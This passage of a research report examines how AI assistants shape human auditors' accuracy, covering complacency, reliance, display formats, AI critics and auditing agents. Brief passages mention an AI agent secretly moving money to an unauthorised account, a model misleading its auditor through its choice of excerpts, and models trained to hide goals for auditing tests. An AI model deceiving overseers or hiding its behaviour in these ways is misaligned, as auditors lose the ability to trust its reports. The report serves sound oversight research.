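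Reading a sample of 100 unflagged transcripts would take about 17 hours, nearly as long as reading all the flagged ones. If the assistant had missed two bad transcripts, the sample would have only a 21% chance of including either, so sampling is an inefficient way to find bad transcripts. It is more useful for detecting that the assistant misses many of them. If the assistant had caught only half of the bad transcripts, leaving 18 unflagged, the sample would have an 89% chance of including at least one of them.

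If the auditor reads 100 of the 884 unflagged transcripts and finds nothing bad, the assistant could still have missed as many as 24 bad ones, at the usual 95% confidence level, which would put its hit rate at only 43%. To rule out more than two misses, the auditor would have to read about 560 unflagged transcripts without finding a bad one, which would take 93 hours.

Random checks of unflagged transcripts are easier to justify when one assistant screens much more material. For 100,000 transcripts with the same rates, reading the flagged ones would take about 1,900 hours, and checking a random sample of 300 unflagged ones would add 50 hours. If all 300 were clean, the auditor could be fairly confident that no more than about 1% of the unflagged transcripts were bad, which would put the hit rate at two thirds or better. Random checks are therefore worthwhile when their result will guide many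 later decisions, or when a miss is so harmful that the auditor should be reading most of the unflagged transcripts anyway. The auditor needs a new sample whenever the model under examination or the assistant changes, because either change can alter what the assistant misses.

Lowering the threshold for a flag is usually a faster way to find more bad transcripts than sampling at random. If the assistant's scores follow the standard bell-curve model, with the same sensitivity as before (a d′ of about 2.6), catching 19 of the 20 bad transcripts instead of 18 would take about 195 flags instead of 116. The extra flags would take 13 hours to read, whereas random reading takes 74 hours for each bad transcript it finds. Flag precision would fall to about 10%, the lowest level that Manzey and colleagues tested. At that level, people who could check alarms still rarely ignored them.

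The assistant could also grade its flags so the auditor reads the most suspicious transcripts first. Evidence from graded alarms is mixed. Wickens and Colcombe gave pilots an intermediate warning for aircraft that were hard to judge. They found no general benefit, and in their first experiment the warning made tracking slightly worse. But those pilots had to react while steering, whereas an auditor can sort a list in advance.

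### Losses on unsafe cases

Besides selecting what people read, the assistant can shift their judgement of a case they are looking at, which may lower accuracy on unsafe cases while raising it on safe ones. This happened in the robot task from Shi and colleagues. When unsafe plans were set out in detail, committees judged 89.7% of them correctly on their own, 81.2% with Sonnet's candidate answers and 84.9% with Gemini's subtasks. Both kinds of help improved accuracy on safe plans.

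The change looks worse when measured by misses. The share of detailed unsafe plans that committees let through rose from 10.3% to 18.8% with Sonnet's answers and to 15.1% with Gemini's subtasks, while accuracy over all the robot tasks in the test set fell by only 2.1 points with Sonnet and 0.6 with Gemini. Sonnet working alone had accepted many unsafe plans that people refused, and people who saw its answers seem to have become more permissive too. Some of the change may again be due to differences between the raters.

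Overall accuracy hides a change like this because it weights every case equally, and it hides more when a larger share of cases is safe. Suppose an assistant had the same effect as Sonnet's answers on people's accuracy on unsafe plans, and raised their accuracy on safe plans by one percentage point. Among 1,000 plans, 20 of them unsafe, people would on average let through 1.7 more unsafe plans and wrongly refuse 9.8 fewer safe ones, so their overall accuracy would rise by 0.8 points.

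Whether this counts as help depends on the costs again. An assistant does more good than harm when:

*b* × rise in hit rate × cost of a miss > (1 − *b*) × rise in false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

Either rise can be negative. Both are negative in the example, and the assistant does net harm if letting an unsafe plan through is worse than about six wrongful refusals. This is almost certainly the case for a household robot, because a wrongful refusal is an annoyance and an unsafe action might start a fire.

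## How people lean on an assistant as it gets better

The crossover formula treats the gain when the assistant is right (G) and the loss when it is wrong (L) as fixed. But both can change with its reliability, because people tend to rely more on an assistant that has worked well for them and less on one that has worked badly. Jain and colleagues found that some forms of help were the most useful when right and the most harmful when wrong, so G and L can also rise together. If people completely ignored a poor assistant, G and L would both be zero. If they followed an excellent one without checking, L would be as large as possible, though wrong advice would be rare.

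### Comparing people with an ideal user

To measure how well people use an aid, researchers work out how well someone could do by combining the two judgements perfectly. An ideal user gives more weight to whichever judgement is more sensitive. If the person's errors and the aid's are independent, and the aid reports how strong its evidence is, the best possible sensitivity is:

ideal d′ = √(person's d′² + aid's d′²)

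Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked people whether images made of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue, when the split was only 52 to 48. An aid that was right 93% of the time (d′ = 3) gave its answer first. Participants knew the aid's accuracy and learned the correct answer after every image.

In the first experiment, participants were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid, but they would have done better by copying the aid's answers. Their sensitivity (d′) rose from about 2.0 to 2.6. An ideal user would have reached about 3.6 and been right 96% of the time, so participants got only about a third of the possible improvement in d′. The table compares their performance with that of several strategies.

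| Strategy | Predicted d′ minus people's actual d′ |
|---|---|
| Weight each judgement by its sensitivity (the ideal) | +1.06 |
| Weight the two judgements equally | +0.97 |
| Adjust one's own threshold optimally after the aid's verdict | +0.75 |
| Answer "orange" if either the person or the aid does | +0.52 |
| Always use the more sensitive of the two | +0.37 |
| Defer to the aid on a random 93% of images | +0.16 |
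| Toss a coin whenever the two disagree | −0.23 |

People came closest to the sixth strategy, but they can't have been using it, because it would have made them agree with the aid much more often than they did. They also seem to have ignored the aid's ratings of how strong its evidence was. When a second experiment left out the ratings, people improved by about as much.

*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated people's inefficient use of automated aids in a more realistic setting, and *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) reports it for deciding whether two photographs show the same face. People use some kinds of advice better than others. According to *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently than people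 and aids did.

### Poor assistants

In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley (2021) compared unaided people with people who had an aid that was 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. Only the 85% and 96% aids helped people tell the cases apart. Yet people came close to the ideal with the 60% aid and fell far short of it with the more reliable ones.

The formula shows why. The table assumes that both kinds of case are equally common, and gives the ideal for someone with a d′ of 2, who is right 84% of the time working alone.

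| Aid's reliability | Aid's d′ | Ideal d′ together | Ideal accuracy together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.5 | 2.1 | 85% |
| 85% | 2.1 | 2.9 | 93% |
| 96% | 3.5 | 4.0 | 98% |

This person would lose about one percentage point by ignoring the 60% aid and 14 by ignoring the 96% aid. A general reluctance to rely on aids therefore protects people from bad aids but also keeps them from benefiting fully from good ones. Because people who ignore an aid perform about as well as they would without it, however bad the aid is, the straight lines in the alarm reviews may also exaggerate the harm from very poor aids.

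However, ignoring an aid can take effort. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, had 36 students sort shapes into circles and ellipses, alone or with an aid that was 82% or 50% reliable. With the 50% aid, which was no better than guessing, the students took longer to reach correct answers than they did alone.

People also don't always recognise poor advice. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues in which GPT-5-mini was wrong more often than right, raters adopted its suggestions 77% of the time when they were right and 61% of the time when they were wrong. A researcher interviewed by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes a similar problem in another study, where people became more accurate when the AI was confident but less accurate when it was uncertain.

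### Complacency and the first failure

Complacency means checking an automated system too rarely and missing its failures as a result. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems. In one experiment it describes, people noticed more of the automation's failures when it was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

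An aid's first failure after a long run of success is particularly dangerous. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students to find faults in a simulated life-support system. Fourteen worked without help. The other 42 had an aid that diagnosed 18 faults correctly in a row and then got one wrong. They had been explicitly warned to check its diagnoses and could get the readings they needed in a few clicks.

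On the first 18 faults, students with an aid were right almost every time, while those without one were right 91% of the time. On the last fault, 18 of the 42 aided students accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 unaided students identified the fault correctly. G was therefore about 9 points and L about 36, which gives a crossover of 0.80. The aid was right on 18 of 19 faults (95%), well above the crossover, and it raised average accuracy by about 6.6 points. L is based on a single fault and could easily be different for another.

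Only some of these mistakes happen because people don't look at the evidence. Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to recognize the error. They had spent less time on each reading than the students who noticed the problem. A log showing that an auditor opened the relevant transcript is therefore weak evidence that the auditor checked it.

People seem to check an aid more carefully after they have seen it fail. Manzey and colleagues describe two earlier experiments of the same kind, in which 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Participants who had never seen the aid fail in training were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without checking them properly. In a second experiment of their own, failures affected behaviour more than a run of correct diagnoses did.

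In 2014, Onnasch, Manzey, Christopher Wickens and Huiyang Li published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments comparing degrees of automation, from systems that only gather information to systems that choose an action and carry it out. People with more automation did better in routine work (a rank correlation of 0.51), but worse when the automation broke down and they had to take over (−0.34). Both correlations were stronger in studies comparing automation that analyses information with automation that also chooses what to do (0.68 and −0.90), though these figures come from six studies at most.

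The meta-analysis is only indirect evidence about reliability, because a system can do more of the work without being right more often. The failures it covered were also complete breakdowns, after which people knew they had to do the task themselves, whereas nothing alerts an auditor when an assistant overlooks a bad transcript.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua) gives a theoretical reason why a better AI could lead to worse decisions. In its model, a person can either make an effort, which always finds the right answer, or accept the AI's recommendation without checking. People always make the effort when the AI is useless, so they are always right, and they don't need to when it is perfect. With an AI in between, they sometimes accept a wrong recommendation because checking doesn't seem worth the effort. Real people can make an effort and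 still be wrong, so the model probably overstates what they lose by relying on the AI.

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge whether job applicants' mathematical ability was above a threshold. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills, so the correct answers were known. Recruiters worked without AI or with an AI that was 75%, 85% or 100% accurate. Dell'Acqua told them roughly how accurate it was and gave them practice rounds with feedback.

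| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters' accuracy | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Decisions that followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Time per application | 20 s | 30 s | 19 s | 19 s |

Raising the AI's accuracy from 75% to 85% did not make the recruiters more accurate. Those with the worse AI were one point more accurate, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). On a second measure, which took the recruiters' confidence into account, their advantage was borderline statistically significant. The clearest difference was in time spent. Recruiters with the 75% AI took longer, while those with the 85% AI took about as long as those with no AI, so the better AI did not clearly make anyone lazier than they would have been alone.

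Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the 85%-accurate AI alone would have beaten the recruiters who used it by more than ten percentage points, so they overruled it too often. He also notes that the instructions described the two AIs differently, for example as performing "very well" or only "well", so it is unclear whether the accuracy figures or the wording changed people's behaviour. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but thinks the difference in time is more likely to.

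The published averages suggest that recruiters made a different mix of mistakes with each AI. They imply that in every 100 decisions with the 75% AI, recruiters overruled about 23 right recommendations and followed only about one wrong one. With the 85% AI, recruiters overruled about 18 right recommendations and followed about seven wrong ones, even though that AI made fewer mistakes. Part of the reason may be that the two AIs made mistakes on different applicants. The 75% AI's mistakes were probably easy to spot, since recruiters rejected nearly all of them despite being right only 72% of the time when working alone.

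### Whether high reliability can do harm again

If an assistant is more accurate than its user, complacency alone can't make the user less accurate on average than they would be without help, because a person who never checks is exactly as accurate as the assistant. But the mistakes that get through may be worse than the ones the assistant prevents. In the life-support experiment, the aid prevented about 1.6 mistakes per student over the 18 faults it diagnosed correctly and caused about 0.36 per student on the one it misdiagnosed. It would have done more harm than good if following the wrong diagnosis was more than 4.5 times as bad as an ordinary mistake.

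People will miss more errors from a more reliable assistant only if their checking gets worse faster than the assistant improves. If reliability rises from 90% to 98%, the assistant makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases instead of 100. A user who caught 85 of the 100 errors missed 15, and would have to catch fewer than five of the 20 to miss more than that.

A drop that large is possible, because people get worse at finding things as those things become rarer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that labellers missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rarer. In one experiment, individuals missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of cases contained one. Combining more people's judgements raised the miss rate further, because most of them were missing the same kind of case.

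But even a sensible user will catch a smaller share of a better assistant's errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who checks AI drafts and knows how often they are wrong. In its example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten minutes, and missing it loses ten hours. If 10% of drafts contain an error, it is best to check each draft for about 12 minutes, which catches 92% of the errors. If only 2% do, it is best to check for about four minutes, which catches 58%. In both cases, between eight and nine errors per 1,000 drafts get through, so the better AI saves the worker time without changing the accuracy of the finished work.

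In this model, the harm comes from trusting the AI more than it deserves. A worker who thinks it errs a tenth as often as it does will let through up to ten times as many errors. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer in place of a person. When told that the drafts had a tenth of their true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. People may well overestimate the accuracy of language models in the same way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which users took fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

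Other recent experiments have found that under-reliance is the bigger problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people who overruled a 75% accurate AI were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. If there were only two possible answers, overruling the AI at random would introduce three errors for each one corrected, so people were not much better than chance at choosing when to overrule it. Some versions of the AI's advice led to better decisions because people followed them more often, but people were no better at recognising when the AI was wrong.

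The question-answering teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) were much better at judging advice. They missed only 3.9% of the opportunities to adopt a right answer from an AI, and wrong advice misled them on 1.7% of the questions they had initially answered correctly. But when the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned their own right answer more than 10% of the time. An auditor who consults several assistants could easily face the same situation, because language models often make the same errors.

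## Verdicts, explanations or evidence: what the assistant shows

How people use an assistant also depends on what it shows them. A fact-checking assistant can give a verdict, explain its reasoning, or quote the web pages it found and let the user decide. Jain and colleagues compared these options using one assistant, so its accuracy was the same for each.

### Ten groups of fact-checkers

Jain and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Pro to check a sentence in five steps. It split the sentence into factual claims, searched the web, selected useful quotations, explained whether they supported each claim and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. Software checked that the quotations matched the search results word for word. The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. They measured confidence as the share of the remaining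 runs that agreed with that verdict.

The assistant was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences but on only 60.5% of the 280 where its confidence was 62% or less. A manager would want to pass these 280 sentences to people, so the main comparison covers only them. Jain and colleagues divided their raters into ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without the assistant, and each of the others saw a different part of its output. All ten groups could do research online, and the nine assisted groups read several warnings that the assistant might mislead them.

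In the table, "better" and "worse" mark statistically significant differences from unaided raters where Jain and colleagues give no exact figure in their text.

| What raters saw | Overall accuracy | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
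| Verdict only | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | No clear change | Better | Worse |
| Reasoning or confidence, but no verdict (two groups) | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | No clear change | 84% | Worse |
| Two opposing outputs ("debate") | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

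(One caption in the paper gives 69.3% for unaided raters, but only 67.3% fits their separate scores on sentences the AI got right and wrong. The 45% is a calculation from the other figures in its row.)

Raters who saw reasoning and a verdict gained about 15 points when the AI was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong. By the crossover formula, that display helps only if the AI is at least 53% accurate. The AI was 60.5% accurate, so the display produced a small gain, which could easily be due to chance.

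Raters who saw only search results and quotations gained 8 points of accuracy when the AI was right and 2.5 when it was wrong. Because they gained in both cases, there is no crossover. The AI was less accurate than the raters on these sentences, yet its quotations raised their accuracy by 6 points overall. The 2.5-point gain could be due to chance, but even if the true effect were a 5-point loss, the crossover would be only 0.38.

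Quotations are not always the best choice, however. If people reacted in the same way to a more accurate AI, the display with reasoning and a verdict would work better than quotations alone once the AI was about 74% accurate. Jain and colleagues saw signs of this on sentences where the AI was more confident. Some other displays did better than quotations on those sentences, but people are also needed less there, because the AI alone is usually right.

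The evidence that verdicts with reasoning do harm (p < 0.001) is stronger than the evidence that quotations help (p = 0.023). With nine displays tested, chance alone would produce at least one difference as large as the quotation benefit roughly one time in five. Quotations also did not do significantly better than most of the other displays, including plain search results.

Every display made raters slower. They took longest with plain search results, even though these didn't improve accuracy. The debate display, which showed one output arguing that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not, had twice as much text as any other, and raters may have ignored it. Jain and colleagues also point out that they had not trained the model to argue for both sides.

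Paying raters for accuracy did not stop wrong verdicts from misleading them. In three further groups, raters who got at least 80% of their answers right received a bonus equal to their hourly pay. On the sentences that the AI got wrong, the bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy from about 61% to 67%. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdict still did much worse on those sentences than unaided raters offered the same bonus. The advantage of quotations fell to 3.5 points and was no longer statistically significant.

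### Practised raters

Quotations no longer clearly helped in a later round, when the same pool of raters had more practice. Unaided raters got 74.1% of the difficult sentences right, up from 67.3%. Raters who saw quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence scored 70.0%, significantly below the unaided group. When the display left out the confidence score, the difference from unaided raters could have been due to chance.

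In the first round, raters who saw everything had done slightly better than unaided raters. The AI had not changed since then, so the crossover for this display seems to have risen from just below the AI's accuracy of 60.5% to somewhere above it, as expected if the threshold is relative. Quotations may have stopped helping because practised raters could find the same pages themselves.

The study's best result, 91.3% accuracy, came from combining the AI's confident verdicts with the votes of raters who saw quotations. The same method with unaided raters had given 89.3%, but practice may account for much of this two-point difference. The raters with quotations took part later, and many had already worked on the task. In the round with practised raters, the method gave 90.3% without quotations and 90.5% with them.

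### Candidate answers and subtasks

Xu and colleagues showed their raters two candidate answers for each question, which are closer to a verdict than to evidence. Showing these answers raised accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, and about two thirds of that improvement came from the 38% of questions that GPT-5-mini got right.

Xu and colleagues read the questions to find out when suggestions helped. They concluded that the main factor was how easily people could check the suggestions. With a long story, for example, raters knew from the suggestion what to look for and could then find the relevant passage.

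Suggestions did harm when checking them was tedious or the question was a matter of taste. On 15 questions, including long logic puzzles and questions about which cartoon caption was funnier, most unaided raters were right, but raters who saw two wrong suggestions answered incorrectly. On another 20 questions, one of the suggestions was right but most raters did not choose it. On some of the hardest questions, the right answer was often the second suggestion, and raters seem to have given more weight to the first.

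In tasks about deception, a suggested verdict could prompt people to look again at behaviour they would otherwise dismiss. A correct suggestion changed the majority's answer in only six cases, but in all of them the AI agent in the transcript was misbehaving and unaided raters had thought its behaviour harmless.

Splitting questions into subtasks changed what raters paid attention to, which sometimes helped accuracy and sometimes hurt it. On a small set of questions about long stories, it raised accuracy from 37.5% to 62.5%. The AI passed almost none of the subtasks to people, so the list of smaller questions seems to have helped by itself. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 8.3% (one right answer out of 12).

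Subtasks reduced accuracy most on the deception tasks. With them, committees got every question wrong, whereas without help they had been right on 57%, 17% and 100% of the few questions in the three deception datasets. The subtasks left out the important question, as in the gardening example. When an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, the AI answered 14 questions about things like spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and left nothing for people to answer. Raters can't make up for the missing question by judging the answers carefully, since each answer may be right.

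### Research after a verdict

Evidence may have less effect on people who have already seen a verdict. In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues describe an experiment in which 106 freelancers each answered 48 difficult questions about surgery, law and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first estimated the probability of each, gave a second estimate after reading an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and gave a final estimate after about 20 minutes of online research. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time, and its actual accuracy was 75%.

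The research made people more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. This happened even in a group that received a $15 bonus for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people treated support for any part of the AI's explanation as support for its conclusion. This could happen with one of their Lojban questions, which offered two translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral. The translations differed by a single word, but the AI's explanation also discussed the phrase for "at the funeral", which was the same in both. A person who looked up that phrase and found that the AI had translated it correctly would have learned nothing about which answer was right.

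Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, is a plausible explanation for these results. Alternatively, questions that mislead a language model may also tend to have misleading search results, in which case people could have become more confident in the wrong answers even without seeing the AI's answers.

Half of the participants also received AI-written questions to guide their research. They scored 73%, compared with 74% for those without the questions. Experts who reviewed the questions thought only about 40% were likely to help. Ten other people, who did the research without any AI, also scored 73%. Recchia and colleagues had not assigned this small group at random, but its scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6 for people who saw the AI's answers. Two of the ten did better than all 106 people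 with AI, and another two did worse than nearly all of them. One would expect this if seeing the AI's answer pulls everyone towards its accuracy of 75%, helping weak researchers and holding back strong ones.

The same pattern appears in the fact-checking experiment. Raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict also had its quotations and search results, but they still did badly when the verdict was wrong. Quotations seem to help people who have to draw their own conclusion, but are much less useful for checking one the assistant has already given.

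### Arguments for both answers

An assistant can also avoid favouring one answer by arguing for both. In their other experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people each answer four questions with help from an older OpenAI chatbot. When asked directly, the chatbot answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Half of the participants read its arguments for both answers before they talked to it, and the other half talked to it without reading them.

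Those who read the arguments were less easily swayed by the chatbot. They were also more accurate on questions it got wrong, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. The final scores were 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, but people's improvement over their first answers did not differ significantly between the groups. Neither group did better than the chatbot's 75%.

Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer although the chatbot was wrong at first. In 20 of them, the chatbot switched to supporting the right answer. In 40, people caught it contradicting itself, worked out the answer from several of its replies, or did both. But looking for contradictions would not work with a model that was consistently wrong or good at hiding its mistakes.

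### Questioning the assistant

An earlier experiment gave more encouraging results. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could get reliable answers from an AI that knew more than they did but often made mistakes. Participants could ask the AI anything, and it saw the question only if they shared it.

| Task | People alone | Best result for AI alone | People with AI |
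|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in many subjects | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% |
| Questions about a long story, with five minutes to answer | 48.6% | 66.9% | 76.8% |

These are large improvements, but they come from only four people on each task. Bowman and colleagues wanted to study people who knew less than the AI, so they left out the best performer in each original group of five, the only one who had beaten the AI. The experiment therefore can't show whether the AI would have helped its strongest users. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which auditors usually don't.

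Recchia and colleagues obtained the data and suggested a simple explanation for the exam results. People may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the AI on the rest. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a right answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If this explanation is correct, the benefit depended on people knowing things that the AI didn't, and it would shrink as models learned more. People probably asked more about the questions they found hard, so the longer conversations don't show that questioning the AI did harm.

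The explanation doesn't account for the story questions, where the length of the conversation made no difference. Participants found it useful to ask the AI for a quotation that contained the answer, which they could check against the story. They could also search the text for distinctive words the AI had mentioned. They couldn't read 5,000 words in five minutes, but they had time to check a sentence. An auditor with a long transcript is in a similar position.

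### When evidence misleads

A verdict is only as good as the assistant's judgement of the whole case, but a quotation can be useful even if the assistant drew the wrong conclusion from it, since the user may interpret it correctly. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this affects their results. They sorted sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right, and the quotations may have been sound for many of the sentences where the verdict was wrong.

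The missing crossover therefore means only that quotations did no measurable harm when the verdict was wrong. Misleading quotations could still do harm. Suppose that people's accuracy rises 12 points when the quotations point to the right answer and falls 20 points when they point to the wrong one. Quotations then help on average only if they point to the right answer more often than a crossover of about 0.63. An assistant whose verdicts are only 60% accurate could still provide quotations that point to the right answer in 85% of cases, which would raise people's accuracy by about 7 points.

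Accurate quotations can still mislead. The assistant may choose an unreliable website, take a sentence out of context or quote only one side. Omissions are harder to notice. Raters in the fact-checking study had to call a claim accurate if there was no reputable evidence against it, so an assistant that failed to find contrary evidence could make a false claim look true. Raters could limit this risk by searching for themselves. An auditor who sees ten harmless excerpts from a transcript too long to read doesn't have that safeguard. A model could deliberately mislead its auditor through its choice of excerpts, without stating anything false.

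People also have to read the evidence for it to help. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. Everyone saw the verdict and how certain the AI was, and could open two documents the verdict was based on. Some also saw a written explanation. Participants rated the documents most useful whether the AI was right or wrong, but used them less when they also had an explanation. Those who trusted the AI more tended to rely on its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to rely on the documents, so the people who most need to check the AI may be the least likely to do so.

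Ease of access probably matters too. Warren and colleagues put the documents a click away on the same screen. In an earlier study they cite, the sources were links to other websites, and people opened at least one only 22% to 28% of the time. When Warren and colleagues ran a trial with no time limit and a simple choice between true and false, people often read the documents and ignored the AI's verdict. The researchers changed the task to make people engage with the AI, but an auditor might be right to read the evidence and ignore the verdict.

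### Judging before seeing the advice

People could also record their own judgement before they see the assistant's. Bowman and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people and AI did worse together when the AI gave its answer and reasons before the person had tried the problem. Jain and colleagues cite evidence that requiring people to make an initial decision can reduce over-reliance.

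A first judgement offers limited protection, however. Everyone in both experiments by Recchia and colleagues gave an estimate before seeing the AI's answer, and they still deferred to it. In the chatbot experiment, people were right 55% of the time at first and 71% after the conversation. The odds they gave the chatbot's answer rose about 4.5-fold on average when it was right, but also more than doubled when it was wrong. We can't tell from these experiments whether people would have deferred more without judging first.

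Judging first also has drawbacks. People have to do the unaided work on every case, so the assistant can't save them that time. They may also become attached to their first answer. On questions about long texts, Xu and colleagues noticed that some raters seemed to reject a right suggestion because they had already formed a strong opinion. For users who are less accurate than their assistant, judging first could lose more right answers than it saves.

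Some of Bowman's participants asked the AI for definitions and individual facts first, and only later for help with the whole question. One of them said that this kept the AI's wrong answers from influencing them too early. An auditing tool could do the same by showing the relevant passages first and its verdict only after the auditor has reached one. The auditor would still get help with the reading, and any disagreement between the two verdicts would mark a case that deserves a second look.

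## AI critics, auditing agents and red-teaming tools

In most of the experiments described so far, people chose between a few possible answers. Evaluators often have the more open task of finding whatever is wrong with an answer, a transcript or a whole model.

### The first critics

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model at OpenAI to write critiques, each pointing out a flaw in an answer. They then asked people to find as many flaws as they could in short summaries. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight of the model's critiques and could adopt any of them. People with the critiques found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer.

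A longer list of flaws is no better if the extra ones are false. Saunders and colleagues therefore had some writers hide a flaw in a summary. The writers later judged whether other people had found the flaw and whether each critique of the summary was valid.

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
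| Invalid critiques per summary | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The last row is calculated from the two above it. The number of invalid critiques rose by about 70% because people wrote more critiques in total, while the share that were invalid barely changed.

The model's critiques were helpful less often than human-written ones, but they still improved people's work, probably because people could check them against the text and discard the bad ones.

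In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues applied the idea to computer code. They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise ChatGPT's answers. They paid contractors to insert bugs into code so that the errors would be known. Other contractors then reviewed the code, either unaided or starting from CriticGPT's comments. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

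CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues also had raters compare critiques of code containing natural bugs, meaning bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself and an earlier rater had noticed. The raters did not know the source of each critique.

| Reviewer | Coverage of serious problems | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
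| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

CriticGPT's developers could adjust the balance between missed bugs and false alarms. Their software generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and chose the one with the highest total of a quality score plus a bonus for each passage criticised. A larger bonus produced longer critiques, with more real bugs and more invented ones. Contractors working with CriticGPT achieved a better balance than CriticGPT alone did at any setting, mostly by deleting bad comments and less often by adding new ones.

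McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would produce the best training data. Invented bugs can also do damage. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) mentions that raters sometimes made mistakes after seeing them, but it doesn't give a rate, so we can't calculate the point at which the harm outweighs the benefit.

McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. When people re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings to only 6%. CriticGPT probably directed people towards bad answers, but some of the difference could come from reviewers who believed a false critique.

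### Detecting an error and identifying it

General-purpose models can now find errors in solutions without special training as critics. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on long solutions whose errors experts had already identified. On difficult medical questions, the best model identified the actual error in 80% of the flawed solutions, compared with 34% for a single clinician. On a set of surgery questions, a majority vote of three clinicians scored 85% and the best model 82%.

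Some models detected flawed solutions equally well but differed in how well they explained the flaws. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at detecting flawed solutions but worse at explaining what was wrong. The hardest set consisted of arguments that reached the right verdict on a computer program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the faulty reasoning in 40% of these, and human experts did so in 26%.

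This difference matters to someone who follows up a critique. If the assistant correctly flags a solution as flawed but misidentifies the error, the user may check the error it described, find nothing wrong and dismiss a correct flag. The experiment did not include people working with the models, so it shows how accurate critics have become but not how much they help users.

### Agents that search for hidden behaviours

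An auditing agent examines a whole model, usually by holding many conversations with it. To test an agent, researchers train a model to behave badly in a specific way and to hide it, then count how often the agent discovers the behaviour. Bricken, Wang and colleagues tested three agents at Anthropic in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025).

| Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
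| Investigator | Discover a model's hidden goal | 13% of single runs, 42% when many runs pooled their findings |
| Evaluation builder | Write a test that separates models with a given behaviour from models without it | 88% of runs |
| Red-teamer | Provoke any kind of bad behaviour | 7 of 10 planted behaviours |

Three of four human teams had already succeeded at the investigator's task. Four teams are too few for a precise comparison, but a single run of the agent was clearly no substitute for a team. Bricken and colleagues had also developed the investigator on this task, which may have raised its score. The red-teaming agent produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to review, so its result of 7 out of 10 depended partly on human work.

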